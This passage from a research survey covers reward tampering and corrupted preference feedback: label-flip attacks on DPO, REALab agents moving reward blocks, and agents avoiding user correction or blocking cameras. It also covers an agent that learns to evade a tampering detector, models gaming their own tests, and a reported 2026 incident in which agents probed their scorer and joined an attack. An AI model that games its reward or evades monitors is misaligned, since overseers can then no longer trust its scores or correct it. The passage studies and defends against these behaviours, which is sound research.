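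The correction multiplies every shift in the labels by 2.5. In the first case, the software has already shrunk the adversary's shift by the same factor, so the correction only returns it to its original size. In the second case, nothing has shrunk the shift, so the correction makes it 2.5 times as large.

Zhou and colleagues find the same factor in preference learning. With good coverage, their error bound is α + c/√n when the corruption comes before the privacy step and cα + c/√n when it comes after. They conjecture that this gap is real and not a weakness of the proof. For poor coverage, they suspect that the true gap is smaller. Corruption after the privacy step is easy, because a user who edits the app can skip that step and send any label.

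They also compared the two orders on GPT-2 large, using 1,697 synthetic comparisons between cautious and risky financial answers, with 10% of the labels corrupted. A language model then judged the trained model's answers against those of the starting model.

| Flip rate of the privacy noise | Win rate, corruption first | Win rate, corruption second |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| 38% | 64.4% | 58.6% |

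The results are in the expected direction, but the test is weak. At the lower flip rate, the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of about 5 points across five runs. The corruption also affected a random 10% of the labels, not labels chosen by an adversary. The order mattered because privacy noise flips some corrupted labels back if it is added after the corruption. About 32% of labels ended up wrong when the noise came second and 34% when it came first, or 40% and 44% with stronger noise.

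### Corrupted records of behaviour

In robotics and similar fields, each comparison is between two whole sequences of behaviour, and an adversary may be able to alter the recordings as well as the labels. Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied this harder problem for a single agent learning from a fixed dataset. According to Zhou and colleagues, Mandal's error limit grows with the fourth root of α when coverage is poor. At α = 0.01, the fourth root is 0.32, compared with 0.1 for the square root. Zhou and colleagues also found that the proof for good coverage mistakenly omits a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards.

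Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, report that a later version of that research reached the square root. They extend the problem to several agents with different preferences, such as cars sharing a road. They measure error by adding up how much each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others kept theirs.

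The method first estimates each agent's reward with a procedure that tolerates outliers. It then keeps every reward function that is close enough to the estimate to be plausible, and looks for policies that perform well across that set. This combines the noise and evidence treatments, since the learner limits the influence of bad labels and keeps track of what the remaining data leaves uncertain.

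The error limit is almost proportional to α when the data have good coverage. It grows with √α when the data cover only one equilibrium and each agent's departures from it. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In both cases, part of the error does not shrink with more data. The calculation is infeasible for large problems unless the designer accepts a weaker kind of equilibrium.

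### Budgets spread over online learning

When an agent learns while it acts, a false label also affects what data the agent sees next, by changing its policy.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an agent that receives labels from M sources, such as annotators, experts and reward models. In each episode, every source compares the agent's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the agent's behaviour may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each source these differences must add up to no more than a budget ω over all T episodes. The budget applies whatever the reason for the differences, so it covers both mistakes and manipulation.

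Their algorithm has a regret of the order of

√(T / M) + ω

Regret here is the agent's total shortfall in the probability that an ideal judge prefers it to the reference policy. The paper also proves that no algorithm can achieve regret below the larger of the two terms, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

With 10,000 episodes, four sources and a budget of 10, the formula gives 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 sources, it gives 10 + 10 = 20. Adding sources beyond 100 helps little, because it reduces only the first term.

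A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is of the order of ω√T, or 1,000 in the example. The learner becomes too confident in a wrong estimate and keeps choosing behaviour that the false labels made attractive. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, since a false label does the most damage where the learner has little other data.

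The guarantee suits sources that depart from the ideal only occasionally. A source that is wrong by 5 percentage points in every episode needs a budget of 500 over 10,000 episodes, and that budget grows in proportion to T. The agent then keeps losing, and adding sources with the same bias doesn't help.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a single source and a stronger adversary. The adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels over the whole run. The agent gets one label per episode, so it can't check a label by asking again. The algorithm also gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, and it fixes each weight before the label arrives so that the adversary can't influence the weight. The regret has one term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes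 and another proportional to C.

The agent in this model maximises its average reward over the worst share of outcomes, which makes it more vulnerable to flips. If it uses the worst 10%, each of those outcomes counts ten times as much as in an ordinary average. The limit on the damage from flips then rises tenfold, while the ordinary learning error rises only about threefold. In the experiments, adding weights to the robust method lowered its regret under all four attacks.

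### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

Filtering out false labels requires guessing which ones the adversary flipped. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai avoid this by removing the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if they were false.

The defence relies on a property of DPO for models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose that the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.8. The label pushes the model in the right direction with a strength of 0.2. If an adversary flips it, it pushes in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.8, so the flip makes a difference of 1. At a probability of 0.3, the two strengths are 0.7 and 0.3, and the difference is again 1. In general, a flip shifts the gradient by

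β × v

where v is the difference between the features of the two answers and β is a fixed setting of DPO. The model's parameters do not appear, so the shift stays the same throughout training. Its size is also the same whichever answer the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate, before training and without knowing which labels are false, how much harm each pair could do.

The simplest version, Trim-K, ranks the pairs by this impact score and drops the top K, where K is at least the number of flips the adversary can make. A softer version keeps them with a reduced weight, which is lowest for the pairs with the highest scores. With N pairs in total, Trim-K keeps the gradient within

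B + K × s / (N − K)

of what it would be with all the original labels. Here s is the highest impact score among the remaining pairs, and B is the error from dropping honest labels. If the gradient stays close, so does the trained policy, however long training runs, as long as the parameters stay within a fixed distance of the starting model.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs score 1.5 and the rest score 0.5. Without a defence, 50 flips can shift the gradient by 50 × 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.075. After trimming, they can shift it by only 50 × 0.5 / 950 = 0.026. But the paper's formula allows B to be as large as 0.1, which would make the total worse than having no defence.

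The formula's limit on B always exceeds the largest shift an adversary could cause in ordinary DPO, not just in this example. The real B can be much smaller, because honest labels that the model already fits exert little push, but calculating it requires the original labels. The guarantee therefore limits the harm but doesn't prove that trimming helps, which has to be tested experimentally.

### How much damage chosen flips did

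Yang and colleagues trained policies on 160,000 comparisons from SHP, a public dataset drawn from Reddit, after flipping 30% of the labels. They flipped labels at random, flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores, or chose flips that would steer the model towards a particular target. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies, to measure how far each trained policy was from one trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

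| Method | No flips | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The same number of flips moved ordinary DPO's policy seven times as far when an adversary aimed them at a target. That distance doesn't measure how bad the policy's answers became, and each adversarial column comes from a single attack.

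Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it did almost four times as badly as no defence. It received the correct flip rate of 0.3, but its correction assumes that the flips are spread evenly. At that rate, the correction makes each flip shift the gradient 2.5 times as far, the same factor as in the privacy example. This restores the average gradient when the flips are random, but increases the error when an adversary chooses them.

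Dr. DPO failed for a different reason. It gives less weight to labels that are improbable according to the model, which helps only while the model is mostly right. Once the model has learned from the adversary's labels, the honest labels that contradict them become improbable, and Dr. DPO gives those less weight instead.

Trim-K worked very well when the adversary flipped the highest-impact pairs, since it removed every flipped label. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, and the other pairs it removed were honest data.

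The penalty in the last two rows discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. It provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, lowering the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming lowered it further, to 0.118. Like a quantilising agent, a model with this penalty learns less from good feedback so that bad feedback can do less harm.

### What the defence costs

A developer who prepares for an attack that never comes loses honest data. When Yang and colleagues removed 48,000 pairs from a dataset with no flips, the policy moved by 0.018. The softer version moved it by 0.007. The penalty moved it more, by 0.069, even when nothing was removed.

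Smaller attacks may not justify this. The researchers repeated the targeted attack on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. Each cell gives the distance for ordinary DPO, then for Trim-K with the penalty. The measure uses only two answers per prompt, so the numbers are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015, 0.030 | 0.035, 0.034 | 0.076, 0.038 | 0.110, 0.039 |
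| HH-RLHF | 0.015, 0.039 | 0.034, 0.048 | 0.083, 0.066 | 0.120, 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010, 0.024 | 0.024, 0.027 | 0.049, 0.029 | 0.071, 0.030 |

Against a 5% attack, the defence moved the policy at least twice as far as the attack did. The defence helped on all three datasets only when the attack was 20% or larger. Yang and colleagues describe their 30% attack as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

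The choice of K mattered less than using the penalty. With 20% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO whether the developer assumed that none or 32% were flipped. Without the penalty, assuming more flips generally made the result worse.

For a neural network, the shift from a flip does depend on the parameters, and the guarantee no longer applies. In a test with a very small network and 30% of labels flipped, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. Recalculating the impact scores during training lowered the 0.115 to 0.106. Nobody has shown that the method works when training changes all the weights of a large language model.

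On SHP, the best method also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a developer knows that 30% of the labels are wrong, but not whether the errors are random or targeted, and wants the smallest expected distance. Among ordinary DPO, robust DPO and Trim-K with the penalty, the best choice is robust DPO if the probability of a targeted attack is below about 4%, ordinary DPO if it is between 4% and 23%, and Trim-K with the penalty if it is higher. These thresholds apply to one dataset and one attack, but they show that even a small chance of an attack can make robust DPO, the standard correction for random flips, a bad choice.

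### An adversary who earns trust first

Signed trust can make use of a consistent adversary, but it represents each annotator with a single number, which can't capture behavior that changes from one comparison to the next. An adversary can exploit this by being honest on most comparisons and lying on the few that matter.

Suppose an annotator answers 90 of 100 comparisons correctly and lies on the other 10. The learner estimates this annotator's accuracy at 90%, which is right on average. On one of the 10 lies, two honest annotators, each 70% accurate, give the correct answer. A learner that weights answers by accuracy compares odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for the lie with odds of (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 for the truth, so it gives the lie a probability of 62%. A majority vote would have given the right answer.

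Inversion also allows the reverse strategy. An adversary can answer unimportant comparisons wrongly until the learner distrusts the adversary, then answer an important one truthfully so that the learner inverts the correct answer. A learner that ignored distrusted annotators would lose only that one label.

One protection is to limit how much any annotator can affect a single comparison, however good their record. Another is to use trusted cases to check answers to the comparisons that would change the agent's behaviour most, since an adversary has the most to gain by lying about those.

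### An outsider who alters the answers

Decoupled approval cancels an offset that the agent's own action adds to every score. But an outsider who intercepts the scores can read the query and change the score based on it, and decoupled approval doesn't cancel that change.

Suppose working has a true approval of 1 and idling has 0. An outsider adds 2 to every score for a query about idling. The agent sees an average of 1 for working and 2 for idling, whatever it was doing when it asked, and learns to idle. Choosing queries independently of the agent's actions doesn't help, because the corruption depends on the question instead of the action.

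The attack fails if the outsider can alter too few of the scores. If they can alter only 40% of the scores for idling, the average for idling is 0.8 and the agent still learns to work. An outsider who could not read the queries and added 2 to every score would also fail, because both averages would rise by 2.

Some protections work equally well against accidents and adversaries because they work wherever the corruption falls. A majority vote over more than 2q observation points is correct whichever q points are corrupt, and the limit on a quantilising agent's regret holds whichever states are corrupt. But both need a reliable value for q. An engineer can estimate the number of sensor failures from past failure rates, but an adversary who can open new accounts can add corrupt raters until they exceed any number the designer planned for.

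## What changes when the agent itself causes the corruption?

If an agent's own actions corrupt its feedback, longer training can add corruption, because training makes any action with an inflated score more common. An outside adversary, by contrast, gains nothing from longer training.

Take the earlier agent, which can earn a true score of 1 by working or a false score of 10 by tampering. It starts out tampering 1% of the time and learns by ordinary policy gradients with a step size of 0.1. If each update equals the average update, tampering spreads like this:

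| Updates so far | Share of steps with tampering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| About 107 | 10% |
| About 122 | 50% |
| About 136 | 90% |

A developer who checked the scores from the first 100 updates would find about 2% of them false, but about 36 updates later, 90% are false. No single error rate describes this agent's feedback, so correcting for a fixed rate will fail. Collecting more data doesn't help either, because the newest data come from the policy that tampers most.

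Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to become more likely as agents become more capable, because a capable agent can more easily find ways to tamper and notice that tampering benefits it. The risk also depends on the task. A robot that stacks boxes can work without influencing its supervisor, but an assistant that has to talk to its supervisor can hardly avoid it. An agent that learns only from old recordings has no opportunity to tamper, but developers are likely to alternate between training an agent and letting it collect new data, which gives it that opportunity again.

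Checking for tampering can also be expensive. In one of their examples, an AI runs a trading firm and finds small changes to the profit calculation that make its assets look more valuable. The owners could expose this by selling everything, but doing so regularly would cost too much, so they find out only after heavy losses.

### Which objectives reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, revised 2021) analyzes which training objectives give an agent a reason to tamper. It draws each objective as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the agent's actions and rewards appear as separate points. An agent has a reason to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its observed reward. This requires a path of arrows from an action, through that thing, to a reward,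 though such a path does not guarantee that the agent has a reason.

Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The person wants diamonds, so the true reward is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. The agent's reward comes from a program with two settings:

observed reward = D × (diamonds in the area) + R × (rocks in the area)

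The settings start out wrong, with D = −1 and R = +1. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. The agent can also switch either setting itself by standing on a particular tile. With one diamond and two rocks, five objectives lead to these results:

| What the agent maximises | What it does | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from whatever program is running later | Sets D and R to +1 and collects everything | −1 |
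| Reward by today's program, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks | −2 |
| Reward by today's program, ignoring later changes to it | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
| The reward the person intends, which it has to learn | Goes to the user first, then collects the diamond | 1 |
| Reward by the program that a fixed, harmless policy would have led to | Collects the diamond | 1 |

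The top row is standard reinforcement learning. Its diagram has a path from the agent's action through the future program to the future reward. The agent observes a reward of 3, the highest available, while the true reward is −1.

An agent that judges future states by its current program gains nothing by rewriting that program, but it can have a reason to protect it. If the agent foresees that the user will correct the program, it also foresees that it will then stop collecting rocks, which scores badly under the current program. It therefore avoids the user, and does worse by the true reward than the agent that rewrote its settings. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too, because the designer was relying on the correction.

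The agent in the third row plans as if its current program will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the example, it passes the user, receives the correction and switches to diamonds. A designer who worries more about accidental changes to the program than about blocked corrections might still prefer the agent in the second row.

As explained earlier, the agent that learns the intended reward has no reason to falsify its evidence, but it does have a reason to get more. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate its user. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and can't learn the relation from data.

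The agent in the last row avoids this difficulty. It learns how the user updates the program, then predicts what the program would have become if the agent had followed a harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It uses real feedback only as evidence for that prediction. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

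All these results depend on the designer's assumption that certain arrows are missing. For example, the program must not affect the world directly. If people can read the program, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent is willing to cooperate.

### When the program is right but its information is wrong

An agent can also give the reward program false information without changing the program itself. In another version of the grid, the program counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the picture, as if it had taped photographs to the lens. It earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then looking at the goal area.

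Everitt and colleagues favour Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate the reward from what the agent believes instead of what the camera shows. An agent that has taped a photograph to its lens can work out from its past actions that the diamond isn't real, and it needs to keep track of this to predict what it will see once the lens is clear. Under this rule, the fake adds nothing to its reward.

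The remedy works only if the reward program can read the agent's beliefs correctly. In a neural network, a belief is a long list of numbers whose meaning can shift with further training. If the program misreads some of these lists, the agent can gain reward by entering the states that produce those lists.

Isolating or encrypting the reward program is a more obvious protection, but according to the paper it probably won't hold against ever more capable agents. The paper also leaves some questions to experiment, because its diagrams show what an objective rewards, but a training algorithm may produce an agent that pursues something else. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with their two versions of decoupled Q-learning, which receive the same feedback but converge to different behaviour.

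### Storing feedback in blocks the agent can move

REALab, the simulator that Kumar and colleagues built at DeepMind, lets researchers see which behaviour emerges. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. REALab stores it in the simulated world, as the distance between two blocks:

value the agent reads = position of offset block − position of base block

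The simulator sends a value by moving the offset block to that distance from the base block's original position. Suppose the base block starts at 0 and the true feedback is 1, so the simulator moves the offset block to 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 31, it reads 31 once, and the simulator moves the block back when it sends the next message. If the agent instead drags the base block to −30, every later reading is 30 too high.

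In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects apples in a large room. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The door opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The researchers score the agent by the apples it collects, regardless of what the blocks show.

Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent on reward that it could not corrupt. They then used that agent's network to supervise the approval-based agents by scoring each action on how much better it was than the average action. The network had learned to collect apples, but its scores were not designed to discourage tampering.

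An episode counted as tampering if the value read ever differed from the value sent by more than 10. Each figure below is the average of two training runs with different random seeds. The researchers tested the trained agents over 5,000 episodes.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
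| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradients on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The bottom row shows how often corruption happens by accident: the blocks shifted in 6% of episodes even though that agent gained nothing from moving them. Kumar and colleagues warn that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline like this one. Compared with this baseline, decoupled policy gradients showed no sign of deliberate tampering, while the standard agent's tampering rate was 72 percentage points higher.

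### What short-sightedness and decoupling each add

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new places and ignored the apples. It gave up immediate reward for a much larger observed reward later.

An approval-trained agent chooses each action for its immediate score. Suppose it stands five steps from a block. A step towards an apple scores 1, a step towards the block scores 0, and moving the block would add 30. The agent goes for the apple because the 30 is too far away to count. If the apple is right next to the block, moving the block scores about 30 at once, so the agent does it. In the videos, the approval agent collected apples as intended until its route brought it close to a block, which it then picked up and carried.

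Decoupling deals with those encounters, because the inflated score then goes to an independently chosen query.

Most of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness together. The standard agent used a form of Q-learning, so it is most comparable to the other Q-learning agents. Approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling cut it further to 12%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of short-sightedness from the effect of replacing the reward with advice from a network that already knew the task.

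Two runs per method is a small sample, but the differences in tampering are larger than the variation the researchers saw. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20% across three seeds. Decoupling lowered the policy-gradient agent's tampering rate by 12 points. That agent's return also rose from 13.4 to 13.7, but returns varied by up to 1 between seeds, so the gain is too small to be meaningful. For Q-learning, the return rose by 2.4, which is harder to attribute to chance.

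Decoupling made little difference in another task, Seek-Avoid, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval-based agent tampered in 1 to 3%, decoupled or not. Uesato and colleagues think the approval-based agents' rates were low because the supervisor in that task had learned to penalise tampering. The experimental evidence for decoupling in REALab therefore comes only from Unlock Door.

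The form of the feedback also affects how much harm a moved block does. When the same simulator sent demonstrations as the number of the action to copy, a constant shift turned one action into another. Agents that learned by imitation then earned roughly a quarter to a half of their usual return. Adding the same shift to every approval score leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

### Training against a tampering detector

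A developer might instead train a second network to detect tampering, and penalise the agent for each detection. Uesato and colleagues tried this with standard reinforcement learning. In tests beforehand, their detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before, and it never stopped an episode of the agent with incorruptible reward.

The detector stopped working once the researchers trained an agent against it. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for the standard agent without a detector, and its true return was only 1.2. In 46% of all episodes, it tampered without triggering a stop.

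The test on the unfamiliar agent measured how well the detector recognised tampering by an agent with no reason to avoid detection. Training against the detector gave the new agent such a reason, and any tampering the detector missed became the most rewarding behaviour to find. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with antibiotic resistance, since a weak monitor leaves behind the behaviour it can't catch.

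The detector did help an agent that had little reason to tamper. When the researchers added it to the agent with incorruptible reward, accidental corruption fell from 6% to 2% and the return stayed high, at 14.4. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest combining detection with a method such as decoupled approval, so that the agent gets no reward for tampering that the detector misses. A developer can also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release the agent. The worst case is a detector that catches tampering early in training and misses it later, because the developer then concludes that the agent has stopped tampering.

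### Removing the reward for setting up a later hack

MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, applies the same short-sightedness to language models. Its name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in state s to maximise

reward now + expected sum of later rewards

while MONA maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The paper uses a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has a reason to control its current state and rewards but not any later ones.

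In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, so narrow tests could let wrong code pass. For example, if the problem is to check whether a number is even, and all ten tests use even numbers, then code that always answers "yes" passes every test.

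Suppose an easy set of tests and a thorough set each earn 1.0 for correctness, and the code then earns 1.0 on the easy set and 0.6 on the thorough one. Ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests because their total reward is 2.0, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. MONA counts only the 1.0 that each set earns at the test-writing step, so it reinforces neither over the other. It then trains the code-writing step on whichever tests the model wrote.

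This pattern held across ten seeds for each method. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and earned a higher observed reward. Its code did worse than the MONA agent's on separate, high-quality tests that it had not written. Both agents received the same rewards at each step. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems to improve much, so the size of the effect may not carry over to normal training.

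In the camera experiment, which involves a longer plan, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Heath checked the data Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network version of this game. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent, with exact approval, never cheated.

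In a simpler version of this game without neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the agent's planning horizon step by step, and the agent went from behaving as intended to blocking the camera. When they added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A developer with a poor overseer therefore has to let the agent plan further ahead, which moves it closer to the point where cheating earns more reward.

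### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection weakens if the overseer looks at what the action led to, as in the loan-approval task described earlier. The agent had to decide on each loan from its own summary, which was supposed to leave out nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, so the agent could gain by including nationality in the summary.

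To test whether an agent's decisions depended on nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, which shows that its decisions did depend on it. The MONA agent's score hardly changed. When approval was based on a frozen copy's results, nationality affected the decisions again, because the approval brought the result of the whole plan back into the agent's reward.

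Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the action will be without seeing what happens next, and they expect this will often be the right choice. Asking better forecasters allows more ambitious plans but can bring the problem back. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden nationality, they would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve of the trick without knowing about it. The method that depends most on results is to wait for the final reward and use it as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

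The loan experiment gives weaker evidence about why agents hide things. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty may not have taught the ordinary agent to conceal it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the agent still didn't mention nationality openly. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

### Hacks that take a single step

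MONA does nothing to prevent a trick that is rewarded in the same step. In the programming task, the model could skip the easy tests and write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA reinforces this just as ordinary training does. Flattering a user in a single reply is another example.

The developer can make steps smaller so that the overseer can judge each one accurately, but a very capable agent might do too much in even a short step. Smaller steps also reduce performance, because MONA discourages every plan the overseer doesn't understand, including good ones. The paper's example is AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because they considered it good enough to monitor for individual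 hacks and fix them.

Decoupled approval can remove the incentive for some single-step tampering, but not the incentive to give an answer that misleads the person rating it. The method's guarantee excludes such self-aggrandizing answers, which are also the most natural way for a language model to influence its own feedback.

### Language models and their scorers

Language models learn to influence the people and programs that score them. Farquhar and colleagues cite three studies from 2024. Wen and colleagues reported that language models learn through RLHF to mislead people. Williams and colleagues studied manipulation and deception by models trained on user feedback. According to Heath's summary, Denison and colleagues found that models progressed from flattery to subtler forms of reward tampering.

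The OpenAI agents that METR investigated in August 2026 went further and sought out information about their scorer. About 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test used a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR analysed these agents' written reasoning and found that the reason they gave most often for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick it or tamper with it.

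Within hours, agents had found a general way to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had clearly cheated, so they mainly wanted to know what it checked. Some deliberately ended their own attempts at the tasks in order to gather information about the scorer for the others. Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, which shows a limit of the causal diagrams. A designer draws the paths by which actions can really affect the score. If no path runs through the agent's activity records, the diagram shows no reason to alter them. These agents tried to alter theirs anyway, because they thought the scorer would look at them. To predict such behaviour, a designer would have to draw the paths the agent believes in.

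The models above each describe a single agent maximising its own reward, so they also can't easily explain why some agents willingly give up their own attempts. An agent that fails its task so that others can pass is either pursuing something other than its own reward or counting the others' success as its own.

The incident provides little evidence about whether decoupled approval or MONA works. METR set out to describe what the agents did and why, not to compare training methods, and it did not examine the earlier incidents during training. METR's findings therefore can't show which training objective, if any, made the agents interested in the scorer. The incident does show that capable agents will put a great deal of effort into understanding a feedback channel. The formal work had assumed this, and REALab had shown it only for agents pushing blocks.

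Both methods change what training reinforces, but an agent may carry habits from training into situations where it no longer learns from its score. Neither paper claims to solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a settled character might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Uesato and colleagues likewise leave open whether an agent could still have tampering incentives after training that prevented tampering.

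### An experiment that would test the proposals

A direct test would repeat the REALab comparison with a capable language model. Researchers would train copies of the model on the same long task, in an isolated environment where the agent can alter the record of its own scores. The copies would differ in whether the agent plans ahead or considers only the next score, and in whether its feedback concerns the action it took or an independently chosen one. All four combinations should receive the same kind of approval, so that the effect of short-sightedness is no longer mixed with the effect of better advice. A fifth copy, with scores it can't alter, would show how much corruption happens by accident.

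The researchers would need more than two seeds and a measure of true success that is never used in training. They should also record tampering throughout training, not only at the end. If the formal analysis is right, tampering should rise with training in the copies that plan ahead and receive feedback on their own actions, and stay near the accidental level in the short-sighted, decoupled copies. Using human supervisors in some runs would show whether people can judge hypothetical actions well enough for the method to work.

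Two additions would cover the cases the theory leaves out. The first would let the agent write replies that mislead the rater about those replies alone. This should defeat both methods if they depend on their assumptions as much as the mathematics suggests. The second would move the trained agents to a new test whose score has no effect on them, to see whether they still investigate the scorer. If the short-sighted, decoupled copies did so as often as the rest, removing the reward for tampering during training would not be enough to prevent what happened at OpenAI.
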